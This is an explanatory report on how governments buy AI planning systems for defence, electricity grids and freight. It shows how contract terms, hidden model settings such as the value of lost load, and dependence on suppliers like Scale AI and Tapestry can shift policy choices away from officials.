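# Government contracts for AI planning systems in defence, infrastructure and public services, and who controls the decisions

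## How governments buy planning systems, and how a decision can move into one

A planning model is software that forecasts, simulates or optimises to recommend how an organisation should use its resources. Governments buy planning models for military operations, electricity grids, freight, hospital capacity and public borrowing. Many of the decisions involved are strategic choices, which commit large resources or set priorities for years, such as where to build power lines or which forces to supply first. Suppliers increasingly build these products on general-purpose AI, and private companies own most of the parts. Besides setting price and delivery, the contract therefore partly determines which officials can see the reasoning behind a recommendation and whether anyone outside the supplier can change it.

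Suppose a defence minister has to decide where to build a supply depot. A supplier's model has ranked three sites and given each a cost and a risk rating. One official remembers that a fourth site, a northern port, topped the list two years ago, and asks what happened to it. The ministry's planners don't know. The supplier's engineer thinks a rule may have excluded the port, or the current version of the model may never have proposed it. The minister approves the top site. She has formally made the decision, but the port's removal may have affected the outcome more than her approval did, and nobody in the room knowingly removed it.

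The US military is already paying for AI planning software. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for Thunderforge, a planning system for the Indo-Pacific and European commands. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025), the military wanted software that drafts operations plans, automatically wargames alternative courses of action and compares their advantages and risks. Intended uses include allocating resources across a whole theatre. Defense One (2025) reported that Indo-Pacific Command planned to use Thunderforge in the second half of an exercise that spring. The prototype contract is evidence of what the government wants, but only weak evidence of how commanders will make decisions.

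### The procurement cycle, and why its phases overlap

For the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, divide a typical military purchase into six phases. In the depot case they would run as follows:

1. Officials assess the operational need: do they want help with siting at all?
2. They turn the need into technical requirements, for instance that the software must compare at least ten sites on cost and exposure to attack.
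3. They explore the market and invite tenders.
4. They evaluate the bids, negotiate and select a supplier.
5. They manage the contract while the supplier delivers.
6. They review the result, and the review informs the next purchase.

Goussac and Boulanin leave logistics and civil uses out of their study, but a health ministry or a grid regulator would recognise the sequence.

The sequence suits aircraft and ships because the requirement stays roughly the same while the supplier builds. It doesn't suit AI software, which developers train, test and retrain, and may update whenever new data arrives. Some suppliers sell the updates as a continuing service over the cloud, so specification, delivery and review go on at the same time. The difficulty is older than AI. Goussac and Boulanin point out that in the 1980s the software engineer Barry Boehm proposed a "spiral" model of development because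 the straight-line method worked badly for complex software. Updates also complicate acceptance because, unlike a bridge, a planning model that a ministry tests and accepts in March may have been replaced by a different version by June.

War compresses the phases further. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reported that technical experts worked beside the staff of US Transportation Command, which moves American forces and supplies, and prototyped dozens of applications during the Iran war. In such a setting, the person who states the need, the person who writes the software and the person who uses it may work side by side.

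Purchasing rules can also merge the trial and production phases. In September 2026 the DIU asked for tools to track space and missile threats, and ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026) noted that a successful prototype may lead to a production contract without further competition. Choosing a supplier for the trial can therefore mean choosing one for the long term. The attraction is speed, and the time saved could be large. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a three-month British fast lane for software and AI. The Ministry of Defence had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award contracts worth more than £20 million.

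How much officials can demand depends on the legal form of the purchase. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman describes the main American routes. The most common one treats AI as ordinary commercial software under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's standard rulebook, so the vendor's usual terms are the starting point. An agency that adds an AI feature to an existing software licence gets the terms of that licence, and one that orders from a central schedule gets the terms the central buyer negotiated. Part 15 of the rulebook gives officials the most room to write their own terms, but the process is slower. An other transaction agreement, often used for a prototype, is outside the rulebook, and the two sides negotiate its terms themselves. A direct award, in any country,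 is a contract that goes to one supplier without competition.

Other terms matter more once the contract is signed. An audit right is a contractual or legal power to inspect a system, its data, its records and any changes to it. A break clause lets the buyer end the contract early at a set date. Whether the buyer can afford to use that clause depends on the switching cost, which is the one-off cost of moving to another supplier, including data migration, retraining and temporarily running two systems at once. Lock-in occurs when leaving costs so much that the buyer stays despite a better offer.

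### The layers of a system and their owners

A planning system that looks like one product on the minister's screen is usually several products layered together. The bottom layer is the cloud, which is computing power and storage that the government rents. Foundation models, such as the language models behind chat assistants, are large general-purpose AI models on which companies build other products. A data platform, such as the Pentagon's Maven Smart System or the NHS Federated Data Platform in England, joins an organisation's data and runs applications on top of it. The application is the part that planners see, with its maps, rankings and sliders. The integrator is the company that holds the government contract and combines its own software with other firms' models and cloud services.

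Scale AI is the integrator for Thunderforge and also supplies the applications. Microsoft provides language-model technology, and the defence company Anduril provides its software platform, Lattice. These roles overlap, since Scale AI says Anduril is building Scale's language-model capability into Lattice's simulation tools. Breaking Defense (2025) reported further "global" subcontractors that neither Scale AI nor the DIU had yet disclosed. In such an arrangement, the customer typically owns its data and holds licences to the rest. If the northern port has dropped off the list, the cause may be in a layer whose owner has no contract with the ministry.

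Apparently separate systems, bought under different contracts, can depend on a shared layer, meaning the same cloud service, data platform or foundation model. Lawrence (2026), in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, reported that Lattice also underpins NGC2, the US Army's new command-and-control system. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, note that customers reach Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through Palantir's platforms, Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's Bedrock service. With a shared layer, many offices can use data entered once, and an engineer can fix a fault for all of them at the same time. But a fault, a price rise or the layer's withdrawal also affects them all.

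Finance ministries have run macroeconomic models for decades, and grid operators have used optimisation programs for about as long, so neither the influence of models on policy nor the worry about it is new. But a patient analyst could read the equations of an older optimising model, whereas a machine-learning system acquires its behaviour from data, in a form that even its developers struggle to interpret. It can also lose accuracy as conditions move away from its training data, even when nobody has changed the system, a problem that CSIS describes as drift. Newer systems also generate the options they compare. In much traditional staff work, people drew up the options and the model scored them, so somebody could at least defend the list of options.

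### Three routes by which a choice moves

A choice can move into the software because the model filters the options. The northern port could be missing from the minister's list for any of four reasons. The model may never have generated it, which is a particular risk with language models because the same request can produce different proposals on different days. A constraint, such as a maximum distance from a railway, may have ruled it out. It may have scored too low, or it may have ranked fourth when the screen shows only three options. Each explanation calls for a different response from the minister, who cannot tell from the finished list which one applies.

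Suppliers tend to describe their list of options as complete. Scale AI has written that such systems, when fully developed, "deliver every option". Air Space Intelligence's *ASI Awarded Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) Prototype OTA* (2026), a press release about a logistics planning tool, makes the more modest claim that the tool will present commanders with "viable options", so the software must still apply some test of viability before a commander sees anything. Human staffs filter options too, often more severely. Jamison (2026), in *ASI, Watchtower Labs Secure DIU AI Logistics Prototype Contracts*, quotes a DIU official who says that military logisticians lack the resources to generate and analyse several courses of action. If she is right, the fair comparison is with the one or two plans that staff would otherwise have produced, and the software may well widen the choice.

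A log of discarded options, with the reason for each, would be evidence of filtering. So would a repeat run in which relaxing one constraint brings back a plan that officials would have taken seriously. Comparing staffs that use AI planning tools with staffs that don't would also help. Scale AI, which sells such tools, acknowledges that senior leaders lack "credible proof" of which ones improve planning, and has therefore called for trials of this kind in every major wargame that uses AI. The proposed trials would measure speed and quality, but to detect filtering, the organisers would also have to record which options each staff never considered.

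Settings can carry a choice even when every option is on the screen. An optimising model needs an objective function, the quantity that it makes as small or as large as possible. Let the depot model minimise

score = cost + *w* × days of shortage,

with cost in millions of pounds and *w* as the price, also in millions, that the model puts on each day a year when units go short. Site A costs 100 and leaves 10 such days; Site B costs 130 and leaves 4. With *w* at 4, A scores 140 and B scores 146, so A comes first. With *w* at 6 the scores are 160 and 154, and B comes first. The order flips at *w* = 5. Whoever typed the number decided how much the country will pay to keep its forces supplied, and that person may have been a contractor filling in a default.

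Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that design decisions of this sort make policy, and that agencies that treat the software as a mere purchase leave that policy to vendors. In one of their cases, the US Department of Agriculture used a system for detecting food-stamp fraud to disqualify several grocers in 2002. The grocers served mainly Muslim East African customers. The system treated large purchases made minutes apart, and whole-dollar amounts, as suspicious. A reporter found ordinary explanations for both patterns. The customers shopped in groups, bought halal meat in bulk and ordered it by the dollar. Applying one model of normal shopping to everybody was a policy decision, whether or not an official recognised it as one. The case concerns enforcement rather than planning, and it shows how the mechanism works but not how common it is.

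Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study in which Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent public-records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction supplied the algorithm and the details of its development. Most had no record of what problem the model should solve or how to measure its success. The study predates today's planning systems, and missing records do not prove that a vendor set the priorities, but they do suggest that proving it would be hard. An investigator would want to know who chose each weight, and whether the ranking changes when the weight is varied within a range that officials find reasonable. If the ranking changes and no official ever approved the value, a priority is being set in the software instead of by officials.

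Officials can also reorganise their work around a system until they cannot act without it. The ministry does not replace its two siting analysts when they retire. Field units start reporting only in the format the platform accepts. The planning round shrinks from ten weeks to two, because the software needs no more time than that. Some years later the minister may still reject a recommendation, but nobody can prepare an alternative before the deadline. This differs from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation when other evidence shows it is wrong. An official with that bias does not overrule the machine even though she could, whereas the minister wants to overrule it but has no other plan to adopt.

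How generative AI shifts the responsibilities of planning staffs is still an open question for the developers of COA-GPT, an experimental US Army platform that generates and compares plans. DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* lists a study of this question among the next steps. Researchers can swap the platform's components, which should make it easier to change suppliers. But a staff that can change suppliers could still be unable to plan without software.

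The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is evidence about only the first kind of dependence. Goodwin and Salem note that the government announced its ban on the company's products as a six-month phase-out. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was close to completing the classified part. Replacing a foundation model under strong political pressure apparently takes months. The break doesn't show whether the staffs concerned could have worked with no model at all. A timed exercise with the system switched off would test this directly. Records of outages, and of planning posts before and after the purchase, would be the next best evidence.

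### Transparency, explanation and audit

People who worry about these routes often ask for "transparency", a word used for three different things. In the narrow sense, transparency means that somebody has published something, such as a contract, a manual or source code. Explanation means that somebody can give the reasons for a particular result in terms an official could dispute. Audit means that somebody independent of both the supplier and the buying office can check the system. The ministry could publish the depot model's entire manual and still have nobody who can explain the model's result for the port.

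A Wisconsin case shows that published documentation can still leave it unclear how a tool works. In sentencing, the state's courts used COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates an offender's risk of reoffending. Its vendor had issued a practitioner's guide, and the state described how the tool compared men with men and women with women. Yet when a defendant took his challenge to the US Supreme Court, as Mulligan and Bamberger recount, the federal government's lawyer argued that it was "unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender". Language models add a complication because they readily write persuasive rationales for a ranking, and those rationales may not describe how the ranking was produced.

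Independent checks can also correct an agency's statements about itself. Washington Technology's *Disclosure for thee but not for me* (2026), an opinion piece, cites a June 2026 inspector general's report on the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The department had not classed its chat tool, VA GPT, as a high-impact use of AI, because its leaders likened the tool to a search engine, an analogy the inspector general called flawed. The department would not have exposed the mistake by publishing more, because it believed its own classification.

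Auditing a system requires access to it, which depends largely on the contract. An auditor would first need the configuration file, for example, to find out why the port vanished. Goussac and Boulanin warn that a supplier's assurance cannot replace a state's own ability to verify it. But a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog argues that commercial purchasing under Part 12 is poorly suited to making suppliers disclose model weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), training data or audit logs. CSIS finds that Britain's standard defence contract conditions were designed around patents and technical documents and do not cover weights, training data or configuration files.

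## Finding the policy choices inside a planning model: electricity grids

An auditor who obtains the configuration file still has to work out which numbers are measurements and which are policy choices. The file may list how much power a line can carry, which an engineer measured, next to the weight given to a blackout, which somebody chose, without marking the difference. Electricity grids are a good place to learn to tell the two apart because researchers have published grid models that anyone can run.

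### Reading an optimising model

Suppose a ministry wants to know which power lines and power stations to build. A much simplified planning model would look for the combination that minimises

annual cost = Σ *c·x* + Σ *f·p* + *V* × Σ *u*

The first sum covers the projects the country might build. Each has a yearly cost *c*, and *x* is 1 if the plan includes the project and 0 if it doesn't. The second sum is the cost of running the power stations, which is the cost *f* of each megawatt-hour (MWh) times the output *p*, added up over every hour of the year. In the last term, *u* is the unmet demand in MWh, and *V* is the model's price for each MWh of it. Economists call *V* the value of lost load.

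The plan also has to satisfy constraints:

1. At every point on the network, the power generated there plus the power flowing in must equal the demand served plus the power flowing out.
2. The flow on each line depends on the line's electrical properties and on the difference in voltage angle between its two ends.
3. No line may carry more than its limit.
4. No power station may produce more than its capacity or, for a wind farm, more than the wind allows.
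5. Total emissions must stay below a cap.

The first two entries are physics, the second in a simplified form, and no minister can change them. The fifth is clearly policy, and most of the others mix physics and policy.

| Entry | Physical or factual part | What somebody has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Line limit | The heat a conductor can bear | The safety margin, and which failures the grid must survive |
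| Project cost *c* | Prices of steel, labour and land | The discount rate that spreads a one-off cost over the years |
| Candidate projects | What engineers could build | Which projects go on the list |
| Demand | Past consumption and weather | Whose planned growth counts, and how certain it must be |
| Value of lost load *V* | Evidence of what outages cost people | Which evidence, and whose losses |
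| Objective function | None | Whether to add up everyone's costs regardless of who pays |

PJM Interconnection runs the grid and wholesale electricity market for 67 million people in 13 American states and the District of Columbia. Its forecasts show how much can depend on the demand figures used in planning. In January 2025 PJM forecast that its summer peak would climb by about 70 GW over 15 years, to 220 GW, mainly because of data centres. It uses the same forecast to procure generating capacity and to plan transmission. Utilities ask PJM to add planned data centres to the forecast, and PJM has standardised these requests so that it can judge whether each project will materialise and avoid counting any twice. How firm a data centre's plans must be before they count is a policy choice, but an optimising model would receive only the resulting demand in megawatts.

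The discount rate is even easier to miss. A power line that costs £1bn and lasts 40 years has a yearly cost of about £47m at 3.5%, the UK Treasury's standard rate for public projects. At 7%, which a private investor might want, the yearly cost is about £75m. A higher rate therefore favours plans with less construction now and more fuel burned later.

### The price of a blackout

Suppose the ministry is comparing two hypothetical plans. Option A costs £60m a year and leaves 2,000 MWh of demand unmet. Option B costs £30m and leaves 5,000 MWh unmet.

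| Value of each lost MWh | Total for A | Total for B | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| £6,000 | £72m | £60m | B |
| £10,000 | £80m | £80m | Tie |
| £17,000 | £94m | £115m | A |

The wires, the weather and the engineering are the same in every row. A costs £30m more than B and prevents the loss of 3,000 MWh, so it is the better choice only if each lost MWh is valued at more than £10,000. Whoever sets that value therefore decides between A and B, as with the price on shortages in the depot model. Other settings can change the £10,000 threshold. If the £60m and £30m were construction costs spread over 40 years at 3.5%, raising the rate to 7% would increase them to £96m and £48m, and the threshold would rise to about £16,000.

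Both £17,000 and £6,000 are real British figures. *The Value of Lost Load (VoLL) for Electricity in Great Britain* (2013), a study by the consultancy London Economics for the government and the energy regulator Ofgem, surveyed households and small businesses and valued lost supply at £16,940 per MWh for a winter weekday peak. The government used that figure to set the reliability standard for its capacity market, which pays power stations to be available. Ofgem put £6,000 into the formula for charging companies that leave the system short, effective from November 2018. The purposes differ, but a contractor who needed an "official" default for the ministry's model could have defended either number.

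The reliability standard comes from a similar calculation. If a kilowatt of new capacity costs about £47 a year and a lost kilowatt-hour is worth £17, the capacity pays for itself once it prevents 47 ÷ 17, or about 2.8, hours of shortage a year. The government settled on three hours a year. At £6 per kilowatt-hour, the same calculation would have given nearly eight hours. The value placed on lost power also depends on how the survey question is worded. London Economics based its headline figure on the compensation people would want for losing power, and got much lower values when it asked what they would pay to keep it.

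Leaving *V* out of the model would hide this judgement without removing it. An official who picks A by instinct still implicitly values avoiding a lost MWh at £10,000 or more, but nobody can challenge the figure because it is never stated. A buyer can put the choice to officials by asking the supplier to report the value of *V* at which the ranking changes, along with the ranking itself. Any minister can then say whether avoiding a lost MWh is worth more than £10,000 of public money, even though few could check the optimiser's arithmetic.

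### Plans that cost almost the same

Suppose the ministry settles on £11,000. A now costs £82m in total and B £85m. The software reports A as the optimum and may not show B at all, although B is less than 4% dearer overall and halves the construction bill. Some ministers would choose B for that saving, and others would pay for the more reliable grid under A.

Modellers can recover such plans with a technique called modelling to generate alternatives. They first find the cheapest plan, then add a constraint that no plan may cost more than, say, 5% above that minimum. They then replace the objective of lowest cost with another, such as the least new transmission, the least onshore wind, or the greatest difference from the plans already found. Each new objective produces another plan within the budget.

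*The near-optimal feasible space of a renewable power system model* (Neumann and Brown, 2021) applies the technique to a model of a fully renewable European electricity system. Allowing costs to rise only 0.5% above the minimum made a wide range of investments possible. Even with a 10% allowance, the system still needed wind power, either onshore or offshore, along with some hydrogen storage and some reinforcement of the transmission network. In that model, a government could avoid many onshore turbines at modest cost, but could not rule out wind power altogether without raising costs by more than 10%.

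A cost difference of a few per cent also looks small compared with how far a real grid has departed from the cheapest path. In *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?*, Evelina Trutnevyte (2016) modelled the British electricity system from 1990 to 2014 and found that the actual path cost between 9% and 23% more than the cheapest one, depending on the assumptions. If ordinary politics and imperfect foresight move a system that far from the optimum, a 4% gap between two plans is a weak reason to hide one of them.

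Somebody still has to choose the 5% and the directions in which to search, and the technique may miss plans that differ in other ways. It also does not correct the inputs, so if the demand forecast is wrong, all the alternatives will be based on the same mistake.

### When a learned model replaces the simulation

Solving the ministry's equations is slow when planners want to test thousands of hours, hundreds of possible failures and many candidate plans. Developers can instead run the physical simulation many times, record the inputs and results, and train a neural network to predict the results. The network is much faster, but it has learned weights in place of equations for the flow of power, and those weights reproduced the simulator's results on the training cases only approximately.

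A small average error can still change a decision. If a line can carry 1,000 MW and a proposed plan would put 1,020 MW on it, a neural network that is wrong by 3% may predict 990 MW, and the plan passes. Errors matter most close to a limit, and they are likely to be largest for rare combinations of failures, because the training data contain few examples of them.

Engineers can check the predicted voltages by putting them back into the flow equations and seeing whether power balances at each point, which takes much less computing than solving the equations afresh. They can also run the full simulation on the winning plan, but this catches only bad plans that the network wrongly passed. A good plan that the network wrongly rejected never reaches the simulator, so the minister misses it, as she missed the northern port. Planners need to simulate a sample of the rejected plans as well.

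If a neural network instead learns from planners' past decisions, its weights mix the engineering with the old policy about which projects deserved approval, and there may be no separate *V* for an official to change.

Some researchers want to move from a neural network trained for one grid to a general model for many. *Foundation models for the electric power grid* (Hamann and colleagues, 2024) proposes training on data from diverse grids and adapting the result to particular tasks, beginning with power flow. In the United States, Brookhaven National Laboratory leads work on a Grid Foundation Model, and Amazon takes part in the associated GridSearch effort. Brookhaven belongs to the federal Department of Energy, but a contractor operates it, and such contractors can claim copyright in software with the department's permission. The agreements between the partners therefore have to settle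 who owns the weights and who may inspect them and the utility data used in training, even though a public laboratory leads the work. State authorities approve most new lines, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the rates and rules of interstate transmission, so the model's owner wouldn't decide what gets built. But if many utilities planned with the same foundation model, one blind spot could appear in all their plans. Amazon, which runs data centres, would also have a commercial interest in those plans, much as Google does at PJM.

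### PJM and Tapestry

Before a new power station can join PJM's grid, PJM studies whether it can connect safely and what reinforcements it would require. In April 2025, PJM announced a multiyear collaboration with Google and Tapestry to speed up this interconnection process (PJM, 2025). Tapestry is a grid-software venture that started inside X, the research arm of Google's parent company, Alphabet. X's *Tapestry* page lists it as a current project, while ENR's *Grid Operator PJM Interconnection Aims Changes to Speed New Capacity Adds* calls it a spin-off.

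The collaboration covers document checking and network modelling. For document checking, Tapestry has built HyperQ, which reads applications and flags errors. According to a Latitude Media article that Google paid for, some applications run to 6,000 pages, and the checks extend to company letterheads and handwritten signatures. The modelling work is more ambitious. In *Google, PJM unveil AI plan to transform electric grid* (Marshall and Behr, 2025), Tapestry's general manager, Page Crahan, says that planners use separate programs, each with its own model of the grid, and have to copy every change from one to the others. Google promises in *Our investment in AI-powered solutions for the electric grid* to combine dozens of databases and tools into "a single unified model of PJM's network".

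HyperQ applies rules that PJM has already written, whereas a unified network model could contain policy choices in its line limits, demand assumptions and project costs. So far, only the document checking is clearly in use. *PJM Interconnection Queue Progress* (Bielak, 2025), a presentation by PJM's director of interconnection planning, lists AI only for finding deficiencies in applications. PJM ran its network studies on other software, including a tool from the company PowerGEM, and used conventional automation to build study cases and allocate the cost of upgrades. Utility Dive reported that Tapestry's unified model would follow in phases, and PJM's executive vice president Aftab Khan said it was too early to estimate how much time it would save.

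PJM had sped up considerably before HyperQ arrived. By July 2025 it had cut its backlog by 63%. Bielak said automation and doubling the staff had cut processing time by 60%, and expected the AI review of applications to be in place only by January 2026.

A much larger claim has since circulated, including in an AI-generated article from gentic.news, *Google-Backed Tapestry Claims 811 Grid Apps Processed in Under an Hour*. In April 2026 PJM (2026) announced that 811 projects, with a combined capacity of 220 GW, had applied by the deadline, but it gave no processing time. It said HyperQ was helping staff to find and assess parts of documents that needed further review. In August, in *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026), PJM was still planning to evaluate the tool's impact over the course of the cycle, and it expected the full studies to take one to two years.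 Software may well be able to read 811 applications in an hour, but PJM must still carry out those studies afterwards.

After screening for technical information and deposits, 715 of the 811 projects remained. Between PJM's April and August lists, the number of solar projects fell by 18%, from 142 to 117, while the number of gas projects fell by 6%, from 157 to 147. The difference could have innocent explanations. Solar farms cover a lot of land, so their developers have more property documents to get wrong, and some applicants may have withdrawn. PJM did not say how many of the 96 lost projects HyperQ had flagged. But a paperwork tool that raised more false alarms about one kind of project could change which power stations get built without anyone altering a rule. To detect this, an auditor would need a log of every flag and the engineer's ruling on it, sorted by technology and size of developer.

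Tapestry developed HyperQ and presumably owns it. PJM's staff can compare what HyperQ flags with the documents. FERC regulates PJM and can examine its records, but Tapestry is not a utility, so outside access to the software would depend largely on the terms PJM negotiated. PJM still decides which applications go forward, under rules that FERC approves. Its board also approves new transmission, including a package of about $6bn in February 2025. Developers and state permitting authorities then determine much of what gets built.

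The network studies are more open than HyperQ. PJM said it would post its summer peak model on 28 August so that developers could estimate their projects' likely effects before deciding whether to stay in the process. If PJM switches to a unified model, it will have to decide whether developers can still run the cases on their own software or can only view results on Tapestry's platform. If they can only view results, they could dispute the assumptions they could see but couldn't recalculate the results.

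Faster processing also has limits. Volts, an energy podcast, introduced an interview with Crahan by doubting that any tool could cut through the regulation of the American grid. PJM's own figures partly support that doubt. PJM has signed agreements for 51 GW of generation, but developers are not building much of it or have had to delay it because of permits and supply chains.

### Google as supplier and customer

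Google is also a large electricity customer in PJM's territory. Krishnan (2026), in *Google, Constellation Nuclear Deal Adds Capacity to Mid-Atlantic Grid*, reported a 20-year purchase agreement that will add 890 MW of nuclear capacity there, and a separate agreement covering 2,700 MW from existing plants. Google takes part in arguments about the market's rules too. At a PJM workshop in February 2026, it argued that large users should have flexibility to procure their own supply and supported arrangements under which they bring new generation (Google, 2026). The company's energy-market team, whose stated work includes reforming energy markets, advertises the Tapestry collaboration in its profile on PJM's website (Google, 2025).

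Data-centre companies and other customers agree that PJM needs more power quickly, but they may disagree about who should pay. PJM's independent market monitor attributes $29.4bn of the $63.6bn in capacity charges from the last four annual auctions (46%) to the whole data-centre industry, not just Google, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A California Utility, Its Grid Operator and Google on AI Power Demand* (2026). Settings that allocate upgrade costs or determine how much planned demand to count could be worth a great deal to a company that owns data centres.

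Access to confidential information may be a more immediate concern than biased settings. PJM keeps project details confidential until it has officially accepted an application, but HyperQ helps to review applications before then. These applications include evidence about land, construction plans and finance. A company like Google, which buys power from developers and looks for data-centre sites, could profit from seeing them early. There is no evidence that Google has done so, but PJM could address this foreseeable risk by publishing the rules that separate Tapestry's access from Google's energy purchasing.

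PJM's announcements of the collaboration do not discuss this overlap. In the 2025 release, Amanda Peterson Corio, then Google's head of data center energy, presented the project as a way to help secure America's electricity needs. The nearest thing to a reply came when reporters asked about coal. Marshall and Behr reported that Khan called PJM "fuel agnostic", while Corio said that Google did not support new coal plants. Khan committed PJM there to neutrality between fuels, but he did not explain how it would detect a supplier's preference inside the software.

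There are also reasons to be less concerned. A supplier that needs electricity has a strong motive to make interconnection work, which would benefit other applicants too. Advanced Energy United, a trade group for clean-energy developers, praised the project. PJM also does not seem to be writing its rules to please data-centre companies. In November 2026 it asked FERC to let it study power plants, transmission and large users together, according to The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*. PJM said the change would show which upgrades data centres required, so that states and utilities could bill the companies directly. It made the request although the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, had warned its board that a combined process might cause longer delays.

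That reform would nevertheless bring the conflict of interest closer to the network model. If PJM used Tapestry's tools for the combined studies, software from Google's corporate family could help to calculate the grid costs of Google's own data centres. PJM would then need somebody independent to repeat a sample of those studies. PJM's standing as a supervisor is also in doubt. ENR reported that in May 2026 FERC's chair, Laura Swett, called its governance "unacceptable".

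### Chile's planning tool

Chile's grid operator, the Coordinador Eléctrico Nacional (CEN), has brought Tapestry's software closer to decisions about what to build. The two began working together in 2021 to simulate the national transmission grid, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's X moonshot factory is helping Chile* (2021). Crahan's *How Tapestry Came to Support a Stronger, Cleaner Grid in Chile* (2024) announced that by September 2024 CEN was deploying Tapestry's Grid Planning Tool in its annual transmission planning. Planners can use the tool to model the grid hour by hour over the next 20 years.

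X's *How Tapestry’s Grid Planning Tool is helping Chile* says that simulations run 86% faster and that planners can run 30 scenarios at once instead of one. Crahan told Utility Dive that some planning processes had gone from several days to a few hours, which roughly fits the 86% figure. Marshall and Behr reported the same figure together with a fall from weeks to minutes, but an 86% cut would reduce two weeks only to about two days. All these figures come from the supplier, and none of them shows that the faster simulations give the same results as the slower ones.

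A trial in the American Midwest came closer to testing that. FERC commissioner David Rosner, whom Utility Dive also cited, said that a regional grid operator had taken two years to study a large group of projects manually. Pearl Street's software then reproduced the study in 10 days, with largely similar results. An auditor would want to see where the results differed, because the projects affected may have faced a different bill for upgrades.

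The 30 scenarios may matter more to Chilean officials than the speed. Officials could vary the demand forecast, the closing date for coal plants and the value of lost load, and see which new lines appear in nearly every plan. But if all 30 scenarios used the same discount rate, they might never learn that the rate had determined the outcome.

Tapestry supplies the tool and CEN's planners use it, but neither makes the final decision. CEN proposes an expansion plan to the National Energy Commission, which prepares its own. Companies can dispute the Commission's plan before an independent panel of experts, and the energy ministry then orders the works by decree. Few users of planning software have such a formal way to object. The panel can judge a dispute well only if it can obtain the scenarios and rerun them, with Tapestry's tool or another model.

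### Open energy models

Open-source models make it much easier to repeat a planning study. *PyPSA: Python for Power System Analysis* (2018), by Brown, Hörsch and Schlachtberger, presents a free toolkit for simulating and optimising power systems, which Neumann and Brown used for their European study. An objector can find the value of lost load in such a model, change it and produce a new plan without the original modellers' permission. If a ministry falls out with the consultants who ran the model, others can take over the code. The ministry, the regulator or parliament still makes the decision, but opponents can test the calculations behind it.

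Open code does not make the grid's data public. American rules restrict detailed network information because it could help an attacker, so public models often use simplified networks. Analysts can use these to compare national strategies, but the networks may be too coarse to show whether one power station would overload a nearby line. Large models can also require expensive commercial solvers, and somebody has to maintain the code and understand the results. A ministry that downloads a free model without employing analysts may come to depend on a consultancy instead of a software company.

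A supported commercial product has advantages for PJM's daily work, because PJM has to process hundreds of applications to a legal timetable and needs somebody to call when the software fails. An operator could buy such a product and still require it to export its assumptions in a form that an open model can read. The same term could go into a contract with a general data-platform company, such as the British grid operator's with Palantir. A regulator or university team could then run a coarser version, vary *V* and the discount rate, and search for plans of nearly equal cost. If the open model produced a very different set of lines, the operator would have to find out whether the difference came from the finer network data or from one of the settings.

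## What models decide in freight, hospital capacity and public debt

Someone who objects to an electricity plan can sometimes download a model and rerun the plan. This is harder in freight, where companies guard their data, and in military supply, where the government does. In hospital forecasting and government borrowing, some methods are public and others are known mainly to a supplier and its customers. The software's influence also varies widely. Some of it only helps companies predict when a port will be busy, while one American system calculated how many vaccine doses each state would get.

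### Freight forecasts that only participants see

The US transport department started Freight Logistics Optimization Works (FLOW) in 2022, after the pandemic disrupted shipping. According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Agency Information Collection Activities; Renewal of a Previously Approved Information Collection* (2026), importers send purchase orders, shipping lines send bookings, and ports, trucking firms and warehouse owners report how much space and equipment they have. The bureau, a statistical agency inside the department, combines this data and compares expected demand with capacity.

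If a region's importers expect 50,000 containers over the next two weeks and its terminals and trucks can move 42,000, FLOW's combined figures show a shortfall of 8,000. An importer might then use another port, and an equipment owner might send more trailers, but FLOW doesn't direct anyone's cargo. After a ship brought down Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge in March 2024, Transport Topics' *Industry Leaders Praise FLOW for Improving Freight Predictions* called FLOW a crucial tool in managing the fallout, although firms would have had to divert their cargo from a closed port anyway.

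Even a plain total involves some judgement. If the bureau drew the region more widely, spare capacity at a second port could hide the shortage at the first. If every importer reacted to the same forecast by switching to the same second port, the queue would move there. Small importers may also be less visible in the totals. According to SupplyChainBrain's *Year of Milestones for USDOT's Supply Chain Data Platform*, the programme had 86 participants and covered three-quarters of ocean container imports, including those of 10 of the largest importers.

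Only participants can see the combined data, through a secure portal, and a company must contribute data to become one. The public sees FLOW figures only if participants authorise their release. The law protects individual reports more strictly. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Frequently Asked Questions about FLOW* says that no government agency or court can require a copy of a company's report, and that a bureau employee who discloses one could go to prison for up to five years. Competitors would probably not share their order books with weaker protection. But the same protection stops an outside auditor from tracing a bad forecast back to the report that caused it. The auditor's best alternative is to compare past forecasts with the containers that arrived.

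Congress has not been watching closely. The department's freight office, which promotes FLOW, had seven people in December 2025. *Multimodal Freight Office* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that the office briefed Congress twice in 2023 but had not since sent it the periodic updates the law requires. Congress nevertheless set aside $3m for FLOW in 2026.

Federal officials still use written plans and review panels to decide which freight corridors matter most and which projects get grants. FLOW could come to inform these larger decisions. The freight office planned to work with the bureau on forecasting tools in 2026, and the bureau is trying out FLOW data in research on freight scenarios.

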